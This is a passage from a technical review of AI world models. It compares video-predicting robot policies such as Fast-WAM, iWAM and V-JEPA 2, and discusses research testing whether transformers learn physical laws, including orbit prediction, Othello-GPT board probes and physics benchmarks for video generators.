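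NVIDIA trained a version of Cosmos 3 on DROID, a large public collection of recordings from a Franka robot arm. By NVIDIA's own figures, it scored 39.7 as a robot policy, against 28.1 for π0.5. As a simulator of robot scenes, the largest Cosmos 3 model scored 26.0, against 23.0 for Ctrl-World, a specialised open model. *Cosmos 3* also reports that RoboArena, an outside evaluation of robot policies, ranked the policy first at the time. That ranking is better evidence than a developer's own trials, but it doesn't measure how accurately the network predicts.

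### Whether the robot has to imagine the future

Predicting video could help a robot by teaching the network about motion and contact during training, or by supplying useful information when the robot acts. Most world-action models predict video at both stages, which makes the benefits hard to separate. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, separated them by building four versions of one system, all from the same pretrained 5-billion-parameter video generator and a 1-billion-parameter action network.

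Fast-WAM trains on the sum of an action loss and a weighted video loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vid}}$$

In Fast-WAM, an attention mask prevents the action tokens from using the future frames, even in training, so the model can run without them. At run time, the video network processes the current view once, and the action network uses the video network's internal features. A second version generates the frames and actions together, like UniWAM. A third generates the frames first and then infers the actions from them. A fourth has Fast-WAM's design but trains without the video loss.

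The table gives success rates on RoboTwin and LIBERO. The RoboTwin rates are averaged over tidy and randomised scenes, with 100 trials per task in each type of scene. LIBERO is a benchmark of 40 tasks for a simulated arm, and its rates are based on 2,000 trials in total.

| Version | Learns to predict video | Generates video when acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
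| Frames and actions together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Frames first | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video loss | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the video loss lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO, while generating video at run time changed them by about a point in either direction. On a real robot folding towels, success fell to 10% without the video loss. The version that generates frames first had the highest success rate of the four, but it took 810 milliseconds per decision, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. The best model overall in that test was π0.5, which had its usual robot pretraining and doesn't generate video.

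Fast-WAM and the frames-first version nearly tie on RoboTwin overall, but their results differ widely on some tasks. In tidy scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 90% of trials and the frames-first version in 50%. When the task was to move a stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM succeeded in 77% of trials and the frames-first version in 89%. Generating future frames evidently changes what the robot does.

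Yuan and colleagues conclude that predicting video may be useful mainly during training. Their design supports this for the conditions they tested, but those conditions were close to the training data. The RoboTwin training set included 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes. Chen and colleagues report a 1.2% success rate in randomised scenes for a Fast-WAM trained only in tidy ones.

### The same comparison on unfamiliar tasks

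In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in November on tasks and in places outside the training data. They used the same video generator as Yuan's team and an action network of the same size, and trained on DROID. Their frames-first model succeeded in 116 of 120 simulated trials and Fast-WAM in 11. On three real tasks (putting blocks in a bowl, moving a pen from a cup to the table and folding a towel), the frames-first model succeeded in 48 of 60 trials and Fast-WAM in 8. Fast-WAM often handled the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after missing a grasp.

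A faulty copy of Fast-WAM probably doesn't explain the gap, because Kapoor's version scored 97% to 98% on ordinary LIBERO, as the original did. The gap was much smaller on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions and instructions. The frames-first model scored 51.6% and Fast-WAM 44.5% when each model's video and action networks were trained together. The scores were closer still, at 54.4% and 51.3%, when the networks were trained one after the other. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the data and the test.

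Generating frames first probably helps because the action network then only has to learn which movement turns one view into the next, a relationship that stays much the same from task to task. The video generator can supply the knowledge of what the task should look like. Fast-WAM's action network has to learn which movement suits each combination of scene and instruction, and DROID covers only some of those combinations. Prompt guidance, which makes generated video follow the instruction more closely, may also explain part of the gap, since many of Fast-WAM's errors were failures to follow instructions.

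Policies that don't imagine the future can still generalise. In the same simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of trials, far more often than Fast-WAM. The results show that imagining the future helped these models, which had much less robot data than π0.5, but they don't show that every robot needs to do it.

Kapoor and colleagues then looked for a way to supply the predicted future with less computation. Stopping a flow-matching generator after its first small step doesn't work well, because its best estimate at that point is an average over all possible futures. If the robot reaches for a cup from the left in half the demonstrations and from the right in the other half, the average shows neither motion.

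Their system, iWAM, learns to jump between two distant points on the path from noise to video, in either direction. With $z_t$ for the video at noise level $t$ and $c$ for the current view and instruction, the jump from level $t$ to level $s$ is

$$z_s = z_t + (s-t)\,v_\theta^{t\to s}(z_t \mid c)$$

where $v_\theta^{t\to s}$ is the average rate of change along the way. During training, iWAM jumps from the demonstrated future to the particular noise that would generate it. It then starts the jump back, and the action network learns from the internal features of that computation. The features and the demonstrated actions thus belong to the same future. At run time, iWAM draws random noise, runs the video network once and acts on its features without producing a picture.

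In simulation, iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of trials, close to the frames-first model's 96.7%, with about a sixth of the latency. A variant succeeded in 51 of the 60 real-world trials, three more than the frames-first model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers ran all of these trials, including those of Fast-WAM.

Xu and colleagues compared four modes of acting within a single network. On their three real tasks, the network succeeded in 53 of 60 trials when it generated frames first, and in 48 when it used a mode that generates no frames. The gap is small, as expected under familiar conditions. They also trained a small router that picks one of the four modes for each short series of actions. With unfamiliar clothes, boxes and backgrounds, the router raised success from 63.3% to 76.7%. It had trained on a few examples from those tasks, so some of the gain may come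 from that extra information.

### What the robot uses its predictions for

If prediction matters mostly during training, the video loss helps shape the features the network learns. The finished robot then runs an action-only policy, which chooses actions without generating a forecast. Its features may still encode how a cup will move, but researchers would have to show that by probing or editing them, as they did for the board state in Othello-GPT.

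If the robot does better by generating a future, it is using prediction more directly, as a picture of the goal and how to reach it. But DreamZero and the frames-first models generate one future that fits the instruction and then imitate it. They don't predict what would happen if the robot acted differently, for example by pushing a cup harder, so a good success rate is little evidence of whether they could.

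Planning makes that question part of the procedure. V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, plans with predictions of abstract features instead of images. Its encoder $f$ first trained on more than a million hours of web video by predicting the features of hidden parts of each clip. The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor $P$ on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. The predictor takes the features of the current view and an action, and outputs the features of the next view:

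$$\hat z_{k+1} = P(\hat z_k, a_k), \qquad \hat z_0 = f(o_0)$$

To act, the system receives a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it:

$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{H-1}} \big\|\hat z_H - f(o_{\text{goal}})\big\|_1$$

The robot carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the search. Because the search evaluates many actions, the predictor must also be accurate for movements an expert wouldn't choose.

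Meta tested its own model, V-JEPA 2, on Franka arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data, with ten trials per task in each. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an action-only policy, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Meta gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of intermediate goals, such as the gripper holding the cup, so it had less to plan itself. The same kind of search took four minutes per action with an earlier Cosmos video generator and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2.

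### Pixels or abstract features

V-JEPA 2 follows a design that LeCun has long advocated. In his view, a network that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details that don't affect decisions, while a network that predicts features can leave those details out.

Feature prediction can fail if the encoder learns to give every frame the same vector, because the predictor would then always be right but the features would be worthless. V-JEPA 2 prevents this collapse partly by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Pixel prediction avoids the problem because the target frames are fixed.

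Ye and colleagues defend video prediction on practical grounds. They argue that pretrained video generators already contain much of what web footage shows about motion, whereas latent world models have to learn it from scratch. This criticism fits older systems better than V-JEPA 2, whose encoder learned from a vast amount of video, though its action predictor was trained from scratch on 62 hours of robot video.

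Uncertain outcomes are harder for a predictor that gives a single answer. Suppose a push will topple an opaque cup if the cup is empty but not if it is full. A video generator can produce either outcome, depending on the noise it starts from. V-JEPA 2's predictor always gives the same prediction for the same input, and that prediction may fall between the two outcomes. Dawid and LeCun propose an extra variable that selects among the possible outcomes, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't use one.

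The two sides also differ less in practice than in name. Current video generators predict compressed features, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In Cosmos 3, each video token covers an area of 32 by 32 pixels over about four frames. These features differ from V-JEPA 2's in that they must preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture.

Results from robots suggest that control doesn't require predicting complete future frames. Fast-WAM performs familiar tasks without generating future frames, and iWAM handles unfamiliar ones without fully generating a frame. *MachEmbodied-U0* (Li Auto, 2026) describes another compromise, LaWAM, which predicts a compact description of the next visual goal and uses it to choose actions. By contrast, Li Auto's own system predicts depth, surface orientation and the motion of each pixel in addition to images.

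These findings support LeCun's claim that a robot doesn't need a detailed image of the future. But Fast-WAM and iWAM both get their features from a video generator, so the findings don't show that training on images is a mistake. Comparing DreamZero's scores with V-JEPA 2's doesn't show which kind of training works better either, because DreamZero's robot followed written instructions, while V-JEPA 2's searched for actions that would match a picture. A fair test would train a video generator and a feature predictor on the same footage and robot recordings, then use both in the same search for actions.

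## Testing whether accurate predictors have learned how the world works

A robot's predictor can match almost everything its camera records and still fail when conditions change, because a low average error covers only the situations in the test data. Let $T(s,a)$ be the true next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ the prediction. Training and ordinary testing both measure

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big)\big]$$

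where $\ell$ penalises the difference and $P$ is the distribution of recorded states and actions. Two predictors that agree on everything in $P$ get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

Suppose a cup that starts at speed $v$, in metres per second, slides about $0.1v^2$ metres before friction stops it. If every recorded push gives a speed between 0.9 and 1.1, the false rule $0.1(2v-1)$ fits to within a millimetre. But at a speed of 2, the cup slides 40 centimetres and the false rule predicts 30. If the table's edge is 35 centimetres away, the rule predicts that the cup will stay on the table, when in fact it will fall.

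Stronger tests can reveal such differences. Researchers can combine conditions that occurred only separately in training, such as a fast push and a slippery table. They can keep the scene fixed and change the action. They can also give the trained network a little data from a related task, such as estimating the friction on the cup, and check whether its answers are correct for the remaining cases.

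### A transformer that predicts orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used planetary motion to test how a model adapts to related tasks. Kepler had described orbits as ellipses, which predict a planet's position very well. Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. The researchers asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the force law.

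They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position as tokens. On new systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

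In Newtonian mechanics, a system's masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how it will move. Vafa and colleagues call these the state. They created 100 small datasets, each labelling 100 examples with a different function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer worked from the state, its copies should give similar outputs for orbits with similar states and different outputs for those with different states. The researchers compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input, and found a poor match. The copies often treated very different states alike and nearly identical states differently.

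The researchers then tested the force itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as

$$\mathbf{F} = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}\,\mathbf{e}_r$$

where $\mathbf{e}_r$ is the direction between them. They fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our own solar system and gave it the true force at 1% of the points. They also scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1. This cancels the masses, so the network needed only the distance and direction of the sun. Its predictions were still poor.

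In a larger version, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions on five samples of other systems. The search returned five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

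The strange formulas show that the network's outputs don't follow Newton's law. They don't show that the network contains five other laws, because a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are bad. The oracle also had an easier task because it was given the masses, and a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass and got much the same result. The test with scaled forces is the clearest evidence because it doesn't involve mass.

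None of these transformers had read any text, but Vafa and colleagues also tried three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contains plenty of physics. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system, with the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict it at the others. Most of the results on the five systems were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to guess what they were predicting. The trial doesn't compare one network with and without language, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

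### Kepler's model in place of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They accept that the transformer didn't learn Newton's law, but blame how it received the data. They also argue that such networks can learn a different model that predicts well.

Part of the problem was the bins. Each bin starts with an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In Vafa's trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors explained only about 86% of its variance, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't work out the distance on which the force depends. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the unexplained share of the variance followed

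$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

for $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data makes it 2.2 times smaller. Gato also codes continuous readings as bins, so it may face the same difficulty, although its 1,024 bins are far fewer.

When the coordinates are entered as plain numbers, the network doesn't have to learn a map. But small errors build up as it continues from its own predictions, and the simulated planet can fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to past positions during training.

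The remaining difference depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. With two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one from which probes recovered the force less accurately.

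It is less surprising than it sounds that the two-position network encodes the force. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet at position $\mathbf{r}_t$ with acceleration $\mathbf{F}_t/m$ moves to

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \frac{\mathbf{F}_t}{m}\,\Delta t^2$$

A network that receives only $\mathbf{r}_t$ and $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ must compute something close to the last term to predict well. Every star in these simulations also had the same gravitational pull, so the network never had to infer a mass. The evidence comes from linear probes rather than fine-tuning on new tasks. The reply therefore explains well why Vafa's transformer failed, but it doesn't show that the repaired networks would pass Vafa's test.

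The two models would respond differently to an action, such as a rocket motor briefly pushing the planet into a new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from before and after the push, whereas a network that uses two positions could predict accurately again within a few steps. Neither team's simulations include actions, and neither Liu's networks nor Vafa's transformers received text.

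### Board states that researchers can edit

Othello-GPT is the best-supported positive case, because changing the board encoded in its activations changes the moves it predicts. Li and colleagues also ruled out memorisation of games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they removed all games starting with one particular move from the training data. The network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The test sequences were new to the network, though some of the removed games lead to boards that also arise from other openings.

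The amount and variety of data also matter here. Another version was trained on about 140,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones. It predicted illegal moves 5.2% of the time, and the best probes misclassified 9.4% of the squares.

To change the model's representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at the latest move until a probe decoded the board they wanted. They had to repeat this at each later layer because attention brings back information about the real board from earlier moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* describes a simpler edit, which adds the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square to the activations at every layer. Adding the "empty" direction, for example, erases a disc.

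More than one network learns to represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can recover the board even from a single-layer version. In the original design, the probes exceed 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence that seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, learn the layout of the board when retrained on Othello moves.

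Vafa and colleagues nevertheless got weak results when they applied their adaptation test to Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on 100 examples, and checked the predictions for other move sequences. Sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label. A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

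The same paper also reports a more favourable result on a new task, deciding which colour had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% without pretraining, so the model had clearly learned something reusable about the board from pretraining. Random labels are a much harsher test, because no simpler property, such as a count of discs, helps to predict them.

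These findings are compatible. The edits show that the network uses an encoded board to choose legal moves. The random-label test measures whether the network relies on the complete board when it learns something unrelated from a few examples, which its original training did not require it to do.

These networks were trained only on moves, so they don't show whether pictures or words would improve the board representation. The closest test is a chess experiment in *StudentSim* (2026), which trains language models to simulate students. A model given both a picture and a written description of the board scored 0.537, against 0.536 for one given only the description, and cost twice as much to train. The description already gave the full position, so the picture could add little. The experiment doesn't test whether pictures help when a network must work out the position for itself.

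### Video outside the training range

Physical scenes have no short list of legal moves to check predictions against, so researchers usually judge a video model by what it generates. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved and collided according to simple mechanics. Given the opening frames, the generators were almost perfect within the range of the training data. They improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, but failed when speeds or sizes fell outside the training range. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example, with similarity depending more on colour than on size, speed or shape.

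Kang's generators were small by current standards and trained only on synthetic scenes. Large commercial generators soon seemed much more capable. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025) that the generator Veo 3 could perform many visual tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Given an image and a written instruction, it could outline objects, detect edges and solve some mazes by generating a video of the solution.

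Calling these results "zero-shot" has the same weakness as it did for CLIP, since web video may contain many examples of the same kind of task. Solving a maze requires finding a path that doesn't cross walls, which is different from predicting how far a cup will slide. The role of language is unclear because the service uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and that model may have solved some of the puzzles. The study doesn't compare Veo 3 with a version trained without text.

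More recent generators still make many physical errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026) tests video generators on 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and surface tension. Each task supplies a first image and a prompt. Software then measures whether the video satisfies a physical relationship fixed in advance, instead of having another model rate how realistic it looks. The test covered 1,280 videos from eight generators. The best generator scored 57.76 out of 100, and scores varied widely between tasks.

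*WorldPhy* (November 2026) tested 13 video world models on 300 robot tasks, using an automatic judge trained on more than 12,000 human ratings. The models were persistently weak at contact causality (what happens when objects touch) and support (what holds an object up). Predicting whether a pushed cup will fall requires both. The two benchmarks rank finished models that differ in many ways, so we can't tell from their scores what language or action data contributed.

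### Changing the objects and the actions

Simulation allows tighter control. For *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated scenes and trained a separate network of about 200 million parameters on each. Given the first frame and the full series of actions, each network generates the frames that should follow.

The researchers then changed one physical feature of each scene. The table gives the squared error on the pixels that move, multiplied by 1,000.

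| Scene | What changed | Within range | Outside range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stacking cubes | Target position | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pushing a rope | Length of rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| Moving a cloth | Size of cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Pushing sand | Amount of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Pouring water | Water level | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Arm with seven joints | Larger workspace | 13.5 | 53.8 |
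| Arm with two links | Goal region | 5.6 | 8.9 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the complexity of a scene matters more than the kind of physics, and that the networks still rely heavily on appearance. The arm with seven joints fits this explanation well, but the rope fits it less well. The rope's error rose almost fivefold, the largest proportional increase, although two numbers are enough to control the pusher.

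Pixel error is also an imperfect measure of how well a model has learned physics. The score for pushing cubes improved outside the training range, yet in some of those videos a cube suddenly disappeared. In the pouring scene, some of the water occasionally vanished while the robot arm moved correctly. For a planner, a missing cube is a worse mistake than a slightly blurred one, even if both produce the same pixel error.

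Some of the failure comes from the design of the network, as it did with the orbits. When Xue and colleagues used attention to connect the frames to the actions, instead of using the actions to rescale each layer, the seven-jointed arm's error over all pixels fell from 6.6 to 4.6 outside the range. Within the range it fell by a larger proportion, from 1.4 to 0.7, so the ratio between the two errors grew. Making the original network four times larger reduced the error outside the range to 4.5.

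The study varies the number of controls, but it doesn't compare networks with and without actions, and none of its networks receives language. When the two grippers holding the cloth could move independently, with eight control values instead of three, the error outside the range fell from 23.8 to 5.5. That is lower than the error within the range, which was 9.4, so the new test videos may have been easier and the drop may not show that richer action data helps. In the cube scene, adding a second pusher raised the error both within and outside the range.

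Zhao and colleagues report that WorldBagel, a single network that learns to follow instructions, choose actions and generate future frames, predicts more steadily than task-specific models when the effects of actions change. This supports joint training, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from language, from actions or from sharing one network.

### Local rules or general laws

One response to these failures is that a useful world model needs only approximate rules that work in the conditions where it is used. Liu points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that people can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations. The formula $\tfrac12 mv^2$ for kinetic energy is also an approximation, and it works well until speeds approach that of light. If a network has only one task, several different world models may work equally well for it.

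Robots offer some support for this view. V-JEPA 2 moved cups in unfamiliar laboratories after training on little robot data, and it looked again after every action. Looking again helps because errors otherwise accumulate. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

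If $\varepsilon$ is 1 millimetre and $L$ is 1.5, the limit is 1 millimetre after one step and 113 millimetres after ten. A robot that corrects its position after each step can therefore use a much cruder model than one that plans ten steps without checking its position.

The opposing view is that reliable planning needs rules that hold under new conditions. A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, so it can choose an action because the prediction is wrong. Suppose a planner uses the false rule for sliding cups and has to move a cup 30 centimetres. It will choose a speed of 2, and the cup will slide off the table, which the planner can't undo by looking again.

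*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also argues that a model should first identify the present state and its causes, and use prediction to help do so, because physical systems change over time and the events that matter most, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data. Liu's own work supports this view. Liu acknowledges that the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still apply, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model must learn the underlying mechanism to predict situations radically unlike its training data.

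The models in Kang's and Xue's experiments failed outside their training range, which supports the demand for more general rules, but both teams measured the generated video, not whether plans made with it succeeded. A fourfold rise in pixel error could ruin a plan if it affects where the cup ends up, or make no difference if it affects only how the arm looks. The case for local rules is good when a robot moves slowly, checks often and can undo its mistakes, but much weaker when it gets only one attempt, as with a fast push near the edge of a table.
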